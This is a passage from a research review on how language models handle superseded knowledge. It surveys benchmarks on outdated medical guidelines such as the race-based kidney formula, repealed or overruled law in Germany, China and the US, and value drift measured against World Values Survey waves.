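A better test would compare how often a model gives outdated answers with how often it makes ordinary mistakes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 721 multiple-choice questions written about real differences between guideline editions. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know."

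| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about five times as often as the two invented answers combined. Some of this difference could be because the old advice resembles the new advice more closely than an invented answer does, but the difference is large. The questions named the year of the newer guideline, so choosing the outdated advice was an anachronistic error.

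Models had much more trouble when Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. The models mostly favored the current advice and made poor use of the year, whereas a model that generally preferred old advice would have done well on these questions.

The researchers also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right year in under 4% of cases. In 13% it favored the new recommendation for every year, including those before it was issued, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

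Accuracy on current advice fell steadily as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in pretraining text, though they didn't count how often.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested models with 363 questions on differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 editions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training cutoffs came before the 2023 edition, did much worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which all scored over 90%.

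That is post-cutoff staleness, and newer training data seems to have fixed it, although the newer models are also more capable in general. COVID-19 may be an unusually easy case, because people wrote an enormous amount about it in a short time, and the older edition had been out for less than two years, so there wasn't a decade of text based on it.

### Outdated advice that was never standard

The DriftMedQA benchmark from Wu and colleagues appears to show a much bigger problem. They took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a conflicting "outdated" version of each, for instance by moving a diagnostic threshold or swapping one drug for another. They used a language model to work both versions into 4,290 patient scenarios, then asked seven models to accept or reject the advice. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the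 altered ones.

The researchers invented the altered versions, so those versions were never standard advice and can't have been common in training text. The result therefore doesn't show that models prefer old medicine. It could arise because models tend to agree with whatever sounds plausible. A model that accepted everything would score 100% on the current versions and 0% on the altered ones. Such a tendency is a real risk in a clinic, but it has a different cause from a preference for outdated advice.

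Wu and colleagues also measured how often models contradicted themselves. When Llama 3 8B accepted at least one of the current and altered versions of a recommendation, it accepted both 45% of the time. Giving the model relevant current recommendations raised the rate to 70%. Training it to prefer the current versions lowered the rate to 43%, and doing both lowered it to 26%. The training and the supplied text used the same 195 recommendations as the test, so it's unclear how well this would work for recommendations outside that set.

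### The kidney formula that included race

Kidney function is a clearer case, because doctors calculate it with a published formula that changed on a known date. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how much blood the kidneys filter. Measuring it directly is difficult, so doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* gives a widely used equation from 2009 as

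$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\,[\text{if female}] \times 1.159\,[\text{if Black}]$$

Here $S$ is the creatinine level in milligrams per deciliter, $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The last factor raises the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%. As *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains, earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants at the same measured kidney function. Researchers later came to see race as a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and a new equation in 2021 dropped it:

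$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\,[\text{if female}]$$

The values of $\alpha$ also changed, to −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the old equation gives 62.8 and the new one 57.5. A value that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so he could be diagnosed under the new equation but not the old one. At Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, the switch to a race-neutral calculation reclassified one in three Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

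Which equation is current depends partly on the region. The American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation recommend the 2021 equation. *CYSTATIN C* notes that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without its multiplier for Black patients. An answer that uses the 2009 equation could therefore be acceptable in Europe, but one that applies the multiplier, 1.159, is outdated under either recommendation.

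*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude on nine questions, asking each model every question five times. All four gave some race-based answers about kidney function and lung capacity. Both OpenAI models sometimes included race in the kidney function calculation even when the question didn't mention it, and justified this with false claims about muscle mass. All four models also described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. They did better on notorious claims, and all of them correctly denied that white people have larger brains.

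Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training may have corrected the best-known falsehoods but missed the formulas. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have gotten the kidney equation wrong because the new version came out in September 2021, the month of the model's reported training cutoff. Timing doesn't explain the skin claims, which were misconceptions and never official guidance.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) later measured the size of the racial adjustment. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, they invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races, and asked three models to estimate each patient's GFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the official ones to the answers. The fitted multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

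GPT-4's multiplier almost matches the discarded 1.159. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's multiplier is stronger evidence of a preference for outdated practice, because the model came out in 2024 and its training data ran well past 2021. But its multiplier is higher than the old equation's, so the model wasn't simply reproducing the formula. Listing a patient's race in the prompt may also have led the model to treat race as relevant. Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompts and made almost no adjustment, so models don't inevitably repeat the old practice.

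These models are now old, and no published study seems to have repeated the kidney test on the models of late 2026. Other retests had mixed results. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* put the same nine questions to Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Its answers about lung capacity had no inappropriate racial content, but it still showed some of the behavior that Omiye and colleagues had reported. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) found that Gemini Pro accepted 24% of false statements about race and biology, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for medical trainees.

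The most recent audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found that models did not reproduce the racial disparities seen in how people assess pain. This doesn't show whether the models still use the old formulas. Deb and Rodman had also found no overall racial difference in models' pain ratings, even though the same models accepted false statements about biology.

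### Giving the model the new guideline

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving models the new guideline keeps them from repeating old advice. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, which GPT-5 extracted from successive guideline editions and then checked. Each model received the earlier recommendation and supporting text from the new guideline, with the years of both, and had to write the updated recommendation.

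GPT-5 graded each answer on three criteria. An answer recognized the revision if it reflected the direction of the change, and was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new guideline. It fully incorporated the revision only if it included every clinically important part. For example, if a guideline replaces one drug with another only for patients with healthy kidneys, an answer that names the new drug but omits the kidney restriction recognizes the revision without fully incorporating it.

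| Model | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

All 14 models recognized far more revisions than they fully incorporated. Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a gap of 20 percentage points between the two. Larger versions of the same model usually scored higher on all three measures, but the gap hardly narrowed.

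This failure differs from a preference for outdated advice, because the prompt contained the new text and the model usually changed the advice in the right direction. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept superseded advice, although 41.5% did not fully incorporate the new text. Even that 5.9% may not have come from the model's memory, because the prompt also contained the earlier recommendation. Most of the other errors involved missing conditions, partial changes, or the wrong patient group or strength of recommendation. Almost a third of the revisions added new advice where the earlier guideline had none.

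The prompt asked for a concise answer, so answers may have left out some detail. Consistent with this, they were less likely to include longer recommendations in full. Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old recommendation. The share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. If old advice were the main obstacle, this instruction should have raised full incorporation more.

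Missing details can matter to patients. Two surgeons reviewed 300 answers, a sample that overrepresented some types of change, and judged that 144 had not fully incorporated the revision. They considered 61 of those clinically wrong.

Models that have to find the guideline themselves face a further difficulty. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search tools, accuracy on current advice changed by between −3 and +6 points. In one failed case the model had found the right guideline, but its search had also returned other documents, and the researchers blame conflicts between them. (The section on correcting a model after pretraining covers the wider evidence that recalled knowledge can override supplied documents.)

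### Training on current recommendations

Huang and colleagues tried to update the model's own knowledge instead. They asked Qwen3-4B whether recommendations from current NCCN guidelines were correct. Whenever it rejected one, they recorded its alternative and its explanation of the difference. Another model turned these contrasts into short-answer, multiple-selection, fill-in-the-blank and extended-matching training questions. In extended matching, several patient cases share one list of possible answers, so answering correctly requires distinguishing between similar recommendations.

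They tested the resulting models on 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, asking for each cancer's stage under current rules. Extended matching raised accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%, compared with 61.5–62.7% for the other formats. It also slightly improved the score on a separate test built from real conversations with clinicians. Supplying documents along with the question helped less, raising accuracy to about 60%. They also tried two knowledge-editing methods, which aim to change what a model says about specific facts without affecting its other answers. One reached 63.8% and the other 57.9%, but both cut the score on the clinicians' test by more than half.

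Some of these gains probably came from correcting ordinary mistakes rather than outdated preferences, because the model's rejected answers didn't have to match any earlier guideline. The most relevant cases, where using an earlier staging rule would change the answer, make up only 2.5% of the test, or about 50 cases. Accuracy on them rose from 56% to 62%, which is only three more correct answers.

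The study also shows how a benchmark can go out of date. Experts found that 92.2% of the liver cancer answers in MedGUIDE, an older test, still agreed with the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of the lung cancer answers did. After extended-matching training, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on the liver questions and fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung questions, even though its accuracy improved on lung cancer cases scored by current guidelines.

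Much stronger models did well on MedGUIDE's lung questions, but their scores may include credit for outdated answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%. If only 43.8% of the answers in the key are still right, it must have given an outdated answer to at least 41% of the questions. MedGUIDE bases its options on an older guideline and may not always include the current answer, so the model may sometimes have been unable to choose it.

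## Law: repealed statutes and overruled cases

A superseded legal rule is often still the right one to apply. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a new statute normally governs only events after it takes effect, so courts may go on applying the old version to earlier events for years. There are exceptions, for instance where a new rule fills a gap in the old law.

A model can therefore apply a repealed rule to recent events or a current rule to old ones, just as it can write code for a library version that is too old or too new. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) notes that most legal benchmarks assume a single fixed rule, so they can't detect either error.

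### One statute, two dates

Suppose a German police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, even though one is available. Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure used to require a judge's order unless waiting would endanger the investigation. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order samples themselves for certain traffic offenses, including drunk driving.

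The order was unlawful if the stop took place on 3 March 2017, but lawful if it took place on 3 March 2018. A model that always applies the same version of the law, whether old or current, gets one of these cases wrong, because the answer depends on the date of the stop and not on when someone asks.

### German statutes

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents a benchmark based on successive versions of six German statutes. A language model wrote 697 questions from these versions. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the questions and accepted 312. They rejected the rest, including questions that had the same answer under both versions.

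The benchmark has three categories of questions. The 115 post-cutoff questions depend on amendments from after 1 November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025, after such objections became valid that January. Another 113 questions require an older version of one provision, as in the blood sample case. The remaining 84 combine several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, because the present limit of €1.5 million did not yet apply.

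The researchers gave the post-cutoff questions to two models whose training data ended before November 2024, and the other questions to three newer models. Each model answered from memory, with web search, and with statutes filtered by the date of the events. Another model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table shows how many answers received full marks for applying the right version of the law.

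| Questions | Model | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 13.9% | 16.5% | 73.0% |
| Post-cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.2% | 55.7% | 71.3% |
| Older law, one provision | GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.1% | 47.8% |
| Older law, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0% | 62.8% | 68.1% |
| Older law, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.4% | 15.0% | 46.9% |
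| Older law, several provisions | GPT-5.2 | 17.9% | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.5% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.5% | 10.7% | 32.1% |

The models' knowledge was severely out of date on the post-cutoff questions. Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of them but never got full marks for its reasoning. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would do about as well. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome on 24%, partly because it declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions.

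The low scores on older law are consistent with recency bias, but they don't measure how often a model applied the current version instead. An answer could also lose marks because the model refused or never identified the provision. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 single-provision questions. The prompt probably encouraged refusals, because it instructed models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and the memory condition provided none.

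Prior and colleagues looked for recency bias by comparing models' scores on questions about events before and after 30 October 2014. Average scores for reaching the right outcome were only 4 to 6 points higher for the later events. The difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 20 to 24 points, perhaps because searches tend to return current law. The researchers call the evidence mixed. Even a clear difference would have shown only that older law was harder for the models, which could also happen if they had read less about it.

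### Which law applies to a Chinese court case

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of recency bias because it recorded the direction of each error. On 1 January 2021, China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Courts had applied the Code in half of them and the earlier statutes in the other half.

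Models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the applicable provisions. Each model's score is the number of provisions for which it and the court chose the same version, divided by the number that either cited. The researchers tested nine models on repeated samples of 100 cases from each half. They also tested adding a short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law is retroactive. The table shows six of the models, all using reasoning.

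| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

All nine models scored at least 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors were citations of the Civil Code where the court had applied an earlier statute. At most 14% were the reverse.

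The models seemed to know the relevant law. They correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or an earlier statute 88–100% of the time, and correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about when each law applies. But both tests offered only two options, which makes them much easier than recalling the law unaided.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can be much better at checking whether a version of a law was in force than at recalling which version was. Asked which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 61%, the best result of any model tested. Given a version and asked whether it was in force, it scored 93%. Reasoning made a big difference only to the second task, where the model scored 64% without it. Most errors on the first task involved only the label that identifies the version,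 which models sometimes left out, so 61% may understate what they knew.

General reasoning ability didn't predict success on the old-law cases. Huang and colleagues compared models' scores on these cases with their scores on three benchmarks of scientific, academic and programming problems. The rank correlations were only 0.15 to 0.19, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both. These figures are imprecise because they rest on 10 to 13 combinations of model and reasoning setting. But the best old-law score without a reminder, 0.29, came from a fairly small model, Qwen3 30B, with no reasoning. The reasoning version of the same model scored 0.02.

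With the reminder, the correlations rose to between 0.47 and 0.70, so models with stronger reasoning benefited more. The reminder gave no rule for choosing between old and new law. A longer version that explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions usually helped somewhat more, raising Qwen3 80B's score from 0.39 to 0.51. Both versions lowered the score for Qwen3 30B without reasoning.

The reminder pointed models to dates already in the case facts, unlike the instruction to be up to date in Hossain and colleagues' tests. In four models the researchers ran on their own computers, the reminder also made next-token predictions less certain wherever the reasoning discussed which law applied. This is consistent with models settling on the Civil Code too quickly without the reminder.

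The researchers tested the reminder only on old-law cases, so it may push models towards older law and make them worse at new-law cases. Results for newer models suggest this trade-off is possible. When GPT-5.6 Sol used a little reasoning instead of none, its old-law score rose from 0.12 to 0.41, but its new-law score fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.32 on old-law cases and 0.72 on new-law cases at its highest reasoning setting. The bias is therefore smaller in some recent models but still large.

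### Overruled precedents in the United States

In the United States, a court decision binds later courts until a court with the authority to overrule it does so. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, each made up of a decision and the later one that overruled it. Five models received the full text of the overruling opinions and were tested on three tasks.

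In the first task, the model had to name the overruled case or cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. In the second, it had to confirm that the later case had overruled the earlier one. Gemini scored 42%, answering "unknown" 131 times, and GPT-5 scored 75%. In the third, it had to judge whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. Both models correctly answered no every time, but they could have done so just by comparing the dates.

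Accuracy on the first task depended on when the Court had issued the overruling decision:

| Date of overruling decision | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 17.6% | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 24.6% | 72.3% | 53.8% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 39.0% | 74.7% | 82.5% |

The earliest period has only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's score there represents six correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training data made up mainly of modern legal text, though they didn't examine that data.

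The models' trouble with old cases does not show that they follow overruled ones, because the test gave them the overruling opinion and measured how well they could read it. A test for outdated preference would ask a legal question that a model would get wrong if it relied on the overruled case, without mentioning that a court had overruled the case.

### Well-known reversals

*Roe v. Wade* should be an easy test of whether a language model treats an overruled case as current law. In 2022, the Supreme Court overruled both *Roe* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in *Dobbs*. *Casey*, decided in 1992, had prohibited states from placing an "undue burden" on abortion. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools and GPT-4 on about 200 questions. In one answer, a research tool presented the undue-burden test as current law. The answer cited a real case that no court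 had overturned, but that case was describing *Casey*.

This was the only question the researchers had tried before they registered their study plan, so it may not be typical. In other examples they found, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law while citing the case that overruled it, and Westlaw's tool repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers don't give a separate error rate for overruled cases. The tools search legal databases, which keep overruled opinions, so some of these errors could come from the search results rather than the model's training.

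Other work doesn't measure how often models apply outdated law either. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked models for the year a court overruled a given case. A model could give the right year and still apply the old rule, as may happen with retracted papers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the *Casey* test only as an example of an outdated answer. In *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024), a model drafts an opinion on university admissions, apparently without information about the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against affirmative action. According to the essay, a model with newer training data should get this right. If so, the error comes from stale training data.

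No published test seems to cover *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court established it in 1984 and overruled it in June 2024. Forty years of opinions and commentary apply the doctrine, and many current models have training cutoffs well after the reversal. An undated question about an agency's powers would therefore be a good test of whether models prefer outdated law. Models might pass because people wrote so much about the reversal, so a fair test would also need less famous cases.

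### Which way models lean

*norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) counts both outdated and too-recent answers on the same questions, so the two kinds of error can be compared directly. Its 880 questions ask for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on stated dates. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 47% correctly. It gave an earlier value 57 times, a later value 49 times, and a value from outside the provision's recorded history 359 times. Most of its errors therefore did not come from choosing an older or newer version of the law, and the rest were split almost evenly between the two. Some of those could also be wrong guesses that happened to match a real value.

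Chance matches also complicate the benchmark's evidence on staleness. Five models gave outdated values 17.8 percentage points more often when the right value had taken effect after their cutoff. But those questions also had more past values that a wrong guess could match. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent value that differed from the right one as outdated, the gap shrank to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

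A follow-up study, *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026), compared Google's Gemma 4 with a version that Norway's National Library had trained further. The main comparison used 503 values that had taken effect before both models' cutoffs, so changes in the law after the cutoffs couldn't explain the errors. Each model gave an outdated value in 5.6% of its readable answers. This was 26 answers for Gemma 4, which more often (at least 31 times) gave a value from after the date in the question.

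These results don't fit a simple rule that models prefer old law, and the Chinese results contradict it. The results as a whole may still fit the frequency explanation, because the version that takes up more of the training text need not be the older one. The Civil Code replaced many separate statutes, so its name may now appear more often than any one predecessor's. Legal publishers also have more reason to replace repealed text than programmers have to update old tutorials.

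In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) state that training data overrepresents current law, but they don't measure this. The models they tested correctly answered only 3% of questions about past French tax rules from memory. That figure is a poor measure of how often such errors occur, because the researchers had removed every question that any model got right in four attempts. They also left out well-known figures, such as the 2018 corporate tax rate, because leading models reliably recall them. This suggests that models can recall old law when enough people have written about it.

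Frequency may not be the only cause. Most people who ask a legal question want today's law, and post-training could teach models to assume this. (The section on weighting and ordering training data by date discusses how training order can produce recency bias.)

The half of the Chinese cases governed by new law comes closest to testing whether models prefer outdated law. Models could have wrongly applied the earlier statutes in those cases but seldom did. Guan and colleagues found something similar in medicine, where models mostly kept to current advice even when the question specified an earlier year. In both fields, models seem to settle on one version and make too little use of the date. Training them to favor the newest law would not fix this and could make them do worse on cases governed by old law.

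## Social attitudes: what survey comparisons show

The mechanism that makes a model repeat an old command could also make it repeat an old social attitude, although no one officially declares an attitude outdated and people don't all change their minds at once.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) raised this possibility early, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that social movements deliberately change the language people use, and that technology built on models trained on earlier text may keep "older, less-inclusive understandings" in place. They called this risk "value-lock", now better known as value lock-in. Their example is the Black Lives Matter movement. As it grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote and updated articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before then would have learned from less complete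 coverage.

The argument covers two failures. The first is staleness. Bender, Gebru and colleagues thought even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. This has become less of a constraint, since OpenAI's stated cutoffs moved from October 2023 for GPT-4o to August 2025 for GPT-5.4. In the second failure, which is closer to outdated preference, new ways of talking about an issue could be "lost in the big-ness of data" even if the corpus includes them. Movements that get little media coverage may hardly appear in the corpus.

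Testing the value lock-in hypothesis requires a dated record of what people thought. The best source is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries many of the same questions since 1981, in rounds called waves.

### Describing an attitude and endorsing it

A model can report that most people in a country disapprove of homosexuality without expressing disapproval in its own advice. Asking a model to estimate survey percentages tests how accurately it describes a population. To find out which attitudes shape its behavior, researchers have to look at its advice, its writing or its decisions, such as how it rates a job applicant. Value lock-in is mainly about the attitudes that shape a model's behavior, but most survey comparisons test its descriptions of a population. Outdated descriptions can still cause trouble, for instance when social scientists use models as a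 cheap substitute for survey respondents.

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three models how society views seven groups, telling them to leave their own beliefs aside. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 placed the groups in much the same relative positions as the human participants did, but gave more positive ratings overall. In creative writing, models portrayed bisexual and nonbinary people more negatively and emphasized their hardships. A stereotype that a model can describe may therefore also affect what it writes. Most of the participants were 35 or younger, so the models were matching the perceptions of fairly young people today, which isn't evidence of outdated attitudes.

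### Forty countries on a map of values

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested whether models' descriptions of national values are out of date. It covered 40 countries that had taken part in at least three of the four survey waves between about 1999 and 2023. The models estimated how a country's adults would answer ten questions, such as how important God is in their lives, whether homosexuality is ever justifiable and whether most people can be trusted. Some prompts named only the country, some named the country and a survey year, and some named neither.

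The researchers turned the answers into a position on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. A country's position on an axis is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,\frac{x_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the country's average answer on item $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation across all respondents. The sign $s_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen so that higher values always mean more secular or more self-expressive. The average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map.

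When the prompt named only a country, all four models came fairly close to that country's latest surveyed position. Their average errors were 0.15 to 0.24, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country. Averaged across countries, their answers were also closer to the latest survey wave than to earlier ones. GPT-5.5's answers, for example, were 0.19 units from the latest wave, 0.22 from the one before and 0.26 from the one before that.

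The researchers then found the closest wave for each country separately. They left out four countries whose values had barely changed and calculated how many years the closest wave came before the latest one.

| Model | Average error | Latest wave was closest | Average lag | Shift towards self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 56% | 4.5 years | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 58% | 4.7 years | +0.118 |
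| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 years | +0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 years | +0.043 |

The last column shows how much further towards self-expression values the models placed countries than the latest survey did.

### Why an unbiased model would also show a lag

These lags look like the three-year lag that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2's factual answers, but the method would produce a lag even for a model with no preference for the past. The closest wave can only be the latest one or an earlier one, so a model that places a country too far ahead still counts as matching the latest wave. A model that places the country too far back may match an earlier wave, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

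Suppose a survey has three waves, six years apart, and a country moves 0.1 units between one wave and the next. Suppose also that a model's answers are centred on the country's latest position, with normally distributed errors along the country's path and a standard deviation of 0.15, roughly the size of the errors in the study. The model's answer will be closest to the latest wave 63% of the time, the middle wave 21% and the oldest wave 16%. Its measured lag will therefore average 3.2 years, even though its answers are up to date on average.

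At the other extreme, a model could match waves at random. Of the 36 countries, 22 had three waves and 14 had four, so random matching would pick the latest wave 30% of the time and be 1.2 waves behind on average. Judging by the survey dates of 28 of the countries, 1.2 waves is about eight years. The models were 0.67 to 0.97 waves behind.

The reported lags fall between these two benchmarks. Daryani and colleagues found that all four were significantly greater than zero, but an unbiased model with ordinary errors wouldn't score zero either. Some of the lag could be real, especially for Claude and GPT-5.5, but this measure can't separate it from noise. Japan's values moved only about 0.15 units per decade and Brazil's 0.14, both less than any model's average error.

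The direction of the errors is more informative. Most of the countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that reflects older attitudes should place them too far towards tradition and survival. On the axis from traditional to secular values, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 did place countries slightly too far towards tradition, by about 0.05 units, while Qwen erred the other way. On the axis from survival to self-expression, three models placed countries too far towards self-expression, the opposite of the error that old text would produce. They included Claude, even though it had the longest lag of the four.

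The self-expression result might not be an error. The latest surveys date from 2017 to 2023, but the models were asked about the present. If countries have kept moving in the same direction, a model with newer information would give answers further in that direction than the latest survey results.

Claude's long lag may also arise because it placed countries too close together on the traditional–secular axis, with only 65% of the real spread. Two of its largest errors were for Japan and South Korea. A model that underestimates how much countries differ will misplace many of them, and some of the wrong positions will happen to be closer to an earlier survey wave.

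### Nearly the same answer for every year

The study has clearer evidence of a different problem: the models make too little use of the year. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed the average error by less than 0.01 units, but that alone proves little, because a prompt without a year already implies the present. When the researchers also asked about earlier years, the models' answers changed less than the countries' attitudes had. In the ten countries where attitudes had moved most steadily in one direction, the share of the change that a model typically captured ranged from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen.

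The models usually got the overall direction of change right, which is easy when most countries move the same way. To test whether the predictions also matched the timing, the researchers compared each predicted step with the real change over the same period and over a different period. If a model has the timing right, its predictions should fit the same period better. Only Gemini's predictions passed this test in every version of the analysis. Six countries had reversed course at some point, and the four models reproduced these reversals in four of 24 cases.

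In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in individual survey questions. They collected 10,360 pairs of results from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Each pair compares answers to the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. They asked six models to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer.

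To compare two sets of percentages, $p$ and $q$, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For $K$ evenly spaced answers, it is

$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(j) - F_q(j)\right|$$

where $F_p(j)$ is the share of people who chose answer $j$ or an earlier one on the scale. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Across all four answers, the distance between the two years is 0.25, which is among the largest changes in the benchmark. A test that looked only at the most common answer would miss it, because "very bad" was the most common answer in both years.

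For each model, Saha and colleagues kept the three quarters of country–question pairs on which its undated prediction best matched at least one survey year. Among the pairs where opinion had changed noticeably, they then checked which year's actual results each prediction was closer to.

| Model | Each closer to its own year | Both closer to the older year | Both closer to the newer year |
|---|---|---|---|
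| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 38.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 39.8% | 45.1% |
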